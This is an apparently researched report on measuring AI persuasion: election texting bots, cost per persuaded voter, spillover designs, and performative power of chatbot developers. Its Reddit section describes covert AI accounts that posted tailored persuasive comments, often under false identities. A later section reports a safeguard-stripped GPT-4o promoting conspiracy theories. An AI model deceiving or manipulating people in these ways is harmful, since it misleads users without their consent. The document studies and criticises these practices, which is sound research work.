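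Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes software that can hold thousands of conversations a day, using material a campaign has approved. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Suppose a chat raises support for the candidate by 10 percentage points among people who reply. On a list of 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply and the candidate gains 170 supporters. The effect on the list is

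0.017 × 10 = 0.17 percentage points

A survey experiment would find an effect of 10 points for the same chatbot, which is 59 times as large. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one measures the effect the campaign gets from contacting the people on its list.

A group supporting Chris Taylor's election in Wisconsin reported an even lower reply rate. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that its virtual assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. With the same assumed effect of 10 points, the assistant would have won about 1,000 supporters. That estimate may be too high, because not everyone who replies has a conversation. In the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

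When so few people reply, the overall result can depend on how the texts affect everyone else. If an unwanted text made the other 98.3% of the list 0.2 percentage points less likely to support the candidate, the campaign would lose slightly more supporters than its chatbot gained.

Low reply rates also make the effect hard to detect. Suppose a chat raises ratings of a candidate by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25. By the sample-size formula used earlier for rare susceptible groups, an experiment in which everybody chats needs about 98 people per group. If only 1.7% reply and the researchers compare everyone on the lists, whether or not they replied, the average effect falls to 0.17 points and the experiment needs about 339,000 people per group.

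A cheaper design sends everyone the same opening text and randomises only the people who reply. Half of them get the persuasive chatbot and half get one that answers questions on topics such as where to vote. This design needs 196 people, which would take about 11,500 texts. It measures the effect on people who reply, and researchers can multiply that by the reply rate to estimate the average effect across everyone texted. It can't measure the effect of the opening text, because everyone receives it.

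### The cost of a persuaded voter

In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 to gain each extra supporter with a chatbot and $100 with an advertisement. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person. Both estimates started from their survey experiment, in which a chat and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points five weeks later.

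| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chat, found through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chat, found through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chat with a paid participant on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

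The assumed effects are very different because the team reduced the video's effect to 1% of what the survey experiment had found, but left the chat's effect at 100%. People in the experiment had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, unlike someone waiting for a YouTube clip to start. The team asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real use, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14% and the highest was 60%.

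If a share x of the survey effect survives, an advertisement costs 0.05 / (0.05 × x), or 1/x dollars, per persuaded voter. At the experts' median of 14%, this is about $7. The advertisement is cheaper than every chatbot method if x exceeds about 2%. These calculations use the team's price of $50 per thousand views, which practitioners had paid around the 2024 election. Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10, and at those prices an advertisement would cost only $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if just 1% of the effect survived.

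The estimate for chatbots is comparatively optimistic, because the paid participants seemed easier to persuade or engage than people who came through Meta. The team also counted any conversation in which the user made at least one statement, though the typical participant in the survey experiment made four. If real chats were half as effective as those in the experiment, they would cost $96 to $148 per persuaded voter. Using newer models, Chen and colleagues later found chatbots about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the same immigration policy. If that lead lasted, costs would fall by about a third.

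Which method is cheaper depends almost entirely on how much of each survey effect carries over outside the survey. Nobody had measured that, so the figures don't show that chatbots are cheaper. Also, a "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a tuition policy five weeks later, who may not vote any differently.

The conversations were also hard to scale. Chatting with all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce roughly 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. A real campaign would perhaps gain fewer, since people may respond more readily to a university. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would gain about 21,000 supporters even with the 1% assumption.

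### The covert experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly joined these discussions using accounts run by AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release.

The Zurich team generated its comments in three ways. A generic version responded to the post. A personalised version also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other language models had guessed from the person's earlier posts. For the third, the team trained GPT-4o on comments that had changed somebody's mind on the forum. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a language model picked one, and the account posted it after a random delay.

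The outcome measure was the "delta", a mark that users award to a comment that changed their view. It is attractive because users decide unprompted that an argument has worked. But a delta records who got credit for a change, and someone else might have caused the same change an hour later.

Suppose an AI replies to 1,000 randomly chosen posts and leaves another 1,000 alone.

| Posts | Poster gave the AI a delta | Poster gave anyone a delta |
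|---|---|---|
| With an AI comment | 100 | 330 |
| Without one | – | 300 |

The AI collected 100 deltas, but human commenters would have changed about 70 of those minds without it. It therefore changed only about 30 additional minds, and counting its deltas would overestimate its effect more than threefold.

This correction wasn't possible in the Zurich experiment, because all three conditions used AI. If posts were assigned to conditions at random, comparing the conditions could show whether personal information made a comment more successful, but not how many people would have changed their minds without any AI comment. The usual success rate of human commenters would be a poor substitute for that missing baseline, since people choose which posts to answer and don't have the best of 16 drafts picked for them. Outsiders can't compare the three conditions either, because the released comments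 aren't labeled with the condition or model that produced them.

Forum users objected mainly to the secrecy. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Nobody had agreed to take part, or to let a model guess their ethnicity and politics. The accounts also used false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed one, such as a trauma counsellor or a survivor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team's preprint is no longer available.

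Jones and colleagues asked their students to agree to some deception in advance. That would not have worked easily on Reddit, because a warning to the whole forum would have prompted users to look for the AI accounts.

### What elections can and can't show

Tadepalli accepts that AI out-persuades experts in studies, but argues that this hasn't carried over to real politics. Study participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and tend to trust what they read, while a real campaign has to interrupt people who would rather be left alone. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly considers persuasiveness easy to achieve but attention hard to get, and views people already hold even harder to change.

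Low reply rates and Kalla's experiment support the argument about attention. Tadepalli's main evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He argues that if these ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

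Polls miss for many reasons, including who answers the phone and who turns out to vote. Suppose causes other than AI advertisements usually shift the result by up to 6 points either way. If Democrats did 4 points better than the polls predicted, the advertisements could have gained Republicans 2 points, had no effect, or cost them votes. The miss would be reasonable evidence against a Republican gain of 10 points, but it couldn't reveal an effect of 0.17 points, the size the texting example suggests.

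Comparing polls with the election result also misses persuasion that happens early. If an advertisement wins over a voter in September, the October polls already count her as a supporter, so she adds nothing to the gap between the polls and the result. Most of the $187 million paid for advertisements that AI had helped to make, which people watched like any others. The natural baseline for those is the advertisement that a human team would have made with the same money, and neither kind of advertisement has much to do with a chatbot's conversations.

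Campaigns could run a proper test without asking anyone how they voted. They could text voters in a randomly chosen half of 1,000 precincts (the small areas in which officials count votes) and compare the official results with those in the other half. If the change in a party's vote share since the last election varies between precincts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error is about half a point. That is small enough to detect a 1-point effect, but detecting a 0.17-point effect would take about 17,000 precincts.

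Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that those five reached few people, though an operation good enough to avoid detection wouldn't appear in the report. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists more recent cases, such as extremist groups using AI to expand their recruitment, but points out that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

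### When people ask for advice

The argument about attention applies much less to a chatbot that people consult for help with a decision than to a persuader who has to interrupt them. Practical guidance was the most common use, at 28.8%, in an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Someone who asks a chatbot which boiler to buy has already received the message, in Chen and colleagues' sense, and may have no firm view to defend.

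Exposure can grow in politics for the same reason. Instead of texting voters, a campaign can try to influence what chatbots tell people who ask about its candidate. A voter who asks then gets the campaign's material without replying to the campaign. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* covers a study that advised campaigns to make their candidates' positions on specific issues clearer online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and often cite YouTube clips of old interviews.

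In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a side moved people towards it. Conversations in which the model only gave information had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Greater exposure to an ordinary chatbot may therefore have little effect on political views unless someone instructs it to argue for a side or changes the information it draws on.

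Decisions about money may differ, because people often know what they think but not what to do about it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to one of four groups. One group learned the recent rate of inflation, one talked to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their budget, one did both and one did neither. This design can show whether the AI changes what people do with a piece of news:

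(news and AI − AI only) − (news only − neither)

Suppose news of high inflation leads people to plan to spend $30 more a month, because they want to buy before prices rise, but only $5 more if they also talk to the AI. The AI has then reduced the effect of the news by $25. In the real experiment, the AI usually advised people to cut back, and its advice changed how their expectations affected both planned and actual spending. A survey of beliefs would have missed most of this effect, because people's uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economics stayed much the same.

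The experiment is still closer to a survey experiment than to ordinary use, since the researchers recruited people on Prolific and arranged the conversation. Researchers could use Kalla's design to study ordinary use by letting people use a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly varying which of two equally good savings accounts it recommends when someone asks. If 20% of users asked and the recommendation changed the choice of 15% of them, the effect on all users would be 3 percentage points, well above the 0.17 points in the texting example.

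Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. This design can measure the effect of having an AI at all, which Kalla's experiment can't. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness (p = 0.03), and the reduction remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI (p = 0.02). Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so demand effects are a concern. People unwilling to go two weeks without AI are also unlikely to have joined.

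Researchers could use the same design to study decisions by asking both groups what they had bought or whether they had seen a doctor. They would have to interpret the baseline carefully, because people in the two-week group wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. For many everyday decisions, then, the alternative to a chatbot's advice is advice from a friend, who can also be wrong or biased.

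## Effects that spread to other beliefs and other people

A conversation with an AI system about one subject can change the user's other beliefs and later decisions. It can also affect people who have never used the system, for example when a user passes on a chatbot's advice to a friend. Researchers call these effects spillover. If spillover reaches people in the control group, that group no longer shows what people would decide without the AI, and the estimate of the AI's effect will be wrong.

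### Beliefs that nobody discussed

Suppose a chatbot convinces Ana that the company that sells savings plan B hides its fees. She may then cancel her insurance with that company, but a survey about savings plans wouldn't record the cancellation.

Costello and colleagues looked for this kind of spillover in their 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories. In one, participants rated the theory they discussed and 15 widespread theories from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The average rating of the undiscussed theories fell by 3.05 points when the AI argued against the participant's chosen theory, and rose by 1.64 points in the control group. The effect was about 4.7 points, a little over a quarter of the 16.8-point effect on the discussed theory. These figures date from before the team corrected its data.

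Participants' ratings of the undiscussed theories they already believed fell by 9.39 points, compared with 3.32 in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, and subtracting it leaves an effect of about 6 points.

Part of this could be a demand effect, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want, since the effect on all 15 theories was only 0.21 standard deviations, about the size of a typical demand effect. But for the theories that people had believed, the gap between the groups was still 5.3 points two months later, which is harder to explain that way.

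Later experiments provide more evidence about the belief being discussed than about spillover to other beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that belief in the discussed theory fell by 10 points, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group.

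*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating the spillover. In its first experiment, 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The model argued for the theory with some people, whose belief rose by 13.6 points, and against it with others, whose belief fell by 12.1. Each group's belief in theories that nobody had discussed moved in the same direction as its belief in the discussed theory. This analysis was exploratory. It supports an effect of the AI's aim on other beliefs, but because the experiment had no neutral group, it can't show how much of the effect came from arguing for the theory and how much from arguing against it.

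The conversations also raised people's trust in AI, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it debunked it. Across all four of the team's experiments, people who initially trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. One conversation could therefore make the next more persuasive, even on an unrelated subject. This is only a possibility, because the researchers didn't randomise trust. Testing it would mean randomly assigning some people to a first chat that builds trust, then comparing how much a second chat on another subject changes each group's beliefs.

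### What users would tell others

Changed beliefs spread only if people express them. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. The team instead counted a post as shared if its writer rated the likelihood above 50 out of 100.

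Conversations that argued against the theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Conversations that promoted the theory had much less effect on what people would post, even when they changed beliefs about as much.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Change in share who would post in favour |
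|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | +8.8 pp |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | +8.5 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | +4.1 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | −20.8 pp |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's figures are negative because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. The team suggests that people are more careful about what they say in public, where sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation.

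The researchers left out a neutral group because, in earlier experiments, people who chatted about something else barely changed their beliefs, but what those people posted might still have changed. If writing a second post makes people about 7.5 points less likely to support the theory in public, then Claude's promotion and the debunking each changed favourable posting by about 16 points. A general loss of interest in posting wouldn't remove the whole asymmetry, because debunking would then have raised posts against the theory by more than 22 points.

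If the asymmetry is real, multiplying an AI's effect on beliefs by the size of its users' audience would overestimate how far the AI could spread a conspiracy theory. It would also underestimate how far debunking could spread, since some people who still privately believed the theory became less willing to promote it.

### Readers of AI-assisted text

AI can also affect other people through the text it helps users write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK write a paragraph on a political issue, then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Writers left the AI's version unchanged 77% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. On scales from 0 to 100, readers who didn't know about the AI rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points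 more confident when the AI had helped.

To measure persuasion, the team asked 7,996 new readers for their views on five political statements before and after they read a paragraph for each statement. Two paragraphs were human-written, two were AI-assisted, and the fifth was a control on an unrelated subject such as coral reefs. The AI-assisted text moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the human-written text did. In a separate experiment with real money, 802 readers entrusted an average of 1.56p more, out of 20p, to writers who had used AI.

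The AI's 1.41-point lead may not apply to AI-assisted writing in general. Röttger and colleagues used the 200 pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least. The AI's lead was 2.87 points in the first set and undetectable in the second. The AI had also changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the 2.87 points may largely reflect how much weak writers gain from help.

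The effect on public opinion could be smaller still, because the study measured movement towards whatever the writer believed. If supporters and opponents of a policy use the same assistant equally often, both sides become slightly more persuasive and the average opinion may stay where it was. The average would move if one side used the assistant more or got more help from it.

### Transmission within a household

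Neither study followed an effect from the AI, through its user, to another person. An older voting experiment shows how researchers could do this. People who live together tend to vote alike, but they may have chosen each other for their similar habits, so this doesn't prove that they influence each other.

Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, studied households with two registered voters. Canvassers gave whoever answered the door either a message encouraging them to vote or a talk about recycling, at random. He then compared the turnout of the people who hadn't come to the door:

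transmission = effect on the other person / effect on the person at the door

Nickerson found a transmission rate of 60% in both of his experiments, meaning that a message that raised turnout by 10 percentage points among people who answered would raise it by 6 points among the people they live with.

People who open the door to strangers may be at home more often or more sociable than others, and so may their partners. The recycling talk makes the comparison fair because both groups consist of households where somebody answered, and they differ only in what the canvasser said. The 60% figure assumes that the message reached the second person only through the first. If some partners overheard the canvasser, the true transmission was lower.

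A chatbot version would recruit couples, let one partner chat about either savings or recycling, and then ask the other partner which plan they would choose. Transmission could be well below 60%, because couples can go to vote together but may never discuss a changed opinion about index funds. It may also fall quickly with social distance. Dahlgaard et al., in *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, cite one earlier study that found that the effects of mailings spread within households but found no sign of spread between households, though another found that effects travelled among friends.

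### When the effect reaches the control group

Suppose a company gives half its staff a chatbot that promotes plan A. Without it, the staff's ratings of the plan would have averaged 50. The chatbot raises users' ratings by 10 points, and users talk to colleagues in the control group, whose ratings rise by 4.

measured effect = (50 + 10) − (50 + 4) = 6

The experiment underestimates the change in users by 4 points because it counts the change in their colleagues as part of the baseline. If only a quarter of the control group talk to users, the control average rises by 1 point and the measured effect is 9 points.

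Spillover can also make an effect look too large. Suppose the company offers a limited number of appointments with a financial adviser, and 20% of staff would normally book one. The chatbot urges users to book early, so 30% of users get an appointment and only 10% of the control group do. The measured effect is 20 percentage points, but the total number of appointments hasn't changed.

This bias is probably small in most online persuasion experiments, because they recruit strangers from all over a country. It is a greater concern in offices, schools and courts. In the bail experiment, for example, one judge decided cases in both groups. Control participants who use AI themselves cause a similar underestimate. Researchers can ask people whether they used a chatbot, but few people could say whether a colleague's opinion came from one.

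### Two-stage randomisation

Researchers can measure spillover by randomising groups as well as individuals.

1. Divide people into groups that have little contact with each other, such as offices in different cities.
2. Randomly assign each office a share of users, for example 0%, 10% or 50%.
3. Within each office, randomly choose the individuals who get the chatbot.
4. Measure everyone's opinion, including that of people without the chatbot.

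The results might look like this:

| Share of users in the office | Users' average | Non-users' average | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50 | – | – |
| 10% | 57 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 4 |

The direct effect is the difference between users and non-users in offices with the same share of users. The indirect effect is the difference between non-users in those offices and people in offices with no chatbot. The total effect on users is the sum of the two, which is 7 points in the 10% offices and 10 points in the 50% offices. Users' ratings are higher in the 50% offices because users also influence one another.

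The change in an office's average combines both effects:

overall effect = indirect effect + share of users × direct effect

This gives 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6 points in the 10% offices and 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 points in the 50% offices. A manager deciding whether to introduce the chatbot for half the staff needs the overall effect of 7, while someone in a 50% office who wants to know how the chatbot would change her own opinion needs the direct effect of 6. An ordinary experiment in the 50% offices would find only the 6 points and could not detect the other 4.

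The design needs more people because colleagues tend to give similar ratings, so each person adds less information. For comparisons between offices, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people measured per office and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' ratings. With 20 people per office and a correlation of 0.05, researchers need nearly twice as many participants as they would if the ratings were independent.

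The groups also have to stay separate. If staff in different cities read each other's posts, the 0% offices are no longer free of influence, and the indirect effect will look smaller than it is.

### Performative power

When a system has hundreds of millions of users, it may be impossible to find a group that it hasn't influenced. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask a different question: how much could the firm that runs a system change people's behaviour by changing the system? They define a firm's performative power as

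P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the population, |U| is its size, and F is the set of changes the firm could make. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now and z_f(u) is what they would do after change f. The function "dist" measures how different the two are, and E averages over chance. The formula adds up these differences over the population (Σ), divides by |U|, and takes the largest average that any change in F could produce (sup). *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, where a platform's power is how far it could alter traffic by changing the forecasts it publishes.

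Unlike an average treatment effect, this measure doesn't let movements in opposite directions cancel out. The average effect of 10 percentage points in the first savings example is therefore only a lower limit on the average distance, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

Testing one change also gives only a lower limit on P, because the firm might have an untested option with a larger effect. Hardt and colleagues show in a simplified market model that a monopoly has the most performative power, especially if it can treat each user differently. In the same model, competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero.

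Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect of search rankings in everyday use. They wanted evidence relevant to the case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. Their browser extension rearranged the results page at random for each search, before the user saw it. It recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people over five months.

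Swapping the top two Google results cut the share of clicks on the original top result from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third cut it by 27 percentage points. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, but the original top result got more clicks in first place than its replacements did, so relevance mattered as well as position. These estimates are less precise as a guide to the public than they look from the number of clicks, because they came from only 85 people, whom the researchers had contacted personally or by email.

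The design assumes that rearranging one search doesn't affect what the same person does in later searches. If a few poor results taught people to distrust the top link, the unaltered searches would no longer be a clean baseline. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore kept the changes small, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. An experiment on Bing in the European Commission's case had ended after a week because its changes made the results noticeably worse.

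### A small push on everybody

To apply the measure to a chatbot, researchers would first have to choose a population, a decision and a list of changes the developer could make. If the decision is choosing a savings account, the changes might include listing one account first, describing it more warmly or recommending it outright. The developer could test every change on the list. An outside team could write a browser extension that swaps the order of two accounts in a reply, but the team would struggle to change the wording convincingly or to reach people who use a phone app, so it would find only a lower limit on the measure.

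They would also have to randomise by person instead of by question, because each reply in a conversation depends on the ones before it and some chatbots remember earlier conversations. Clicks would no longer be enough to measure the outcome, because people open accounts on other websites, sometimes weeks later. To include people who only hear about the advice, the developer could vary the share of users who get the change from city to city, then survey non-users as well.

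A change's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how strongly it affects them. In the search experiment, on pages with a shopping box, the combination of demoting the top result and adding advertisements and boxes lowered that result's share of clicks by about 25 percentage points. These pages accounted for only 3.2% of clicks, so the average loss over all clicks would be 0.8 points. Swapping the top two results had a smaller effect on each search, but a firm could do it on nearly every page, which would make the average loss 19 points.

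Suppose a chatbot has 300 million users and 20% of them ask it about savings. If its wording slightly favors plan A and raises the share of those users who choose it by 2 percentage points, the plan gains 1.2 million customers. If another chatbot raises the share by 20 points but only a million people ask it about savings, the plan gains 200,000.

A push in the same direction on everyone also doesn't average out. If 10,000 human advisers have equal numbers of clients, and each adviser independently leans towards plan A or plan B by about 10 points, their leanings mostly cancel. The average push across all clients will typically be only 10/√10,000 = 0.1 points from zero. If the clients all switch to a chatbot that leans 2 points towards A, each gets a smaller push, but the overall bias is 20 times as large. The advisers' leanings would cancel less if they all earned commission on the same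 plan.

Competition between chatbots reduces this problem only if their biases differ. Röttger and colleagues tested assistants from three developers and never found two that significantly distorted readers' impressions in opposite directions. If three equally popular chatbots all favour plan A, an experiment on one will measure about a third of their combined effect, and users who switch between them will get similar advice.

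Small uniform effects are also hard for outsiders to detect. In the example with 300 million users, the average effect on all users is 0.4 percentage points. If about half of them would choose plan A anyway, an experiment needs roughly 245,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Each group would be under 0.1% of the chatbot's users, so the developer could run the experiment easily, but an outside team would struggle to recruit so many people.
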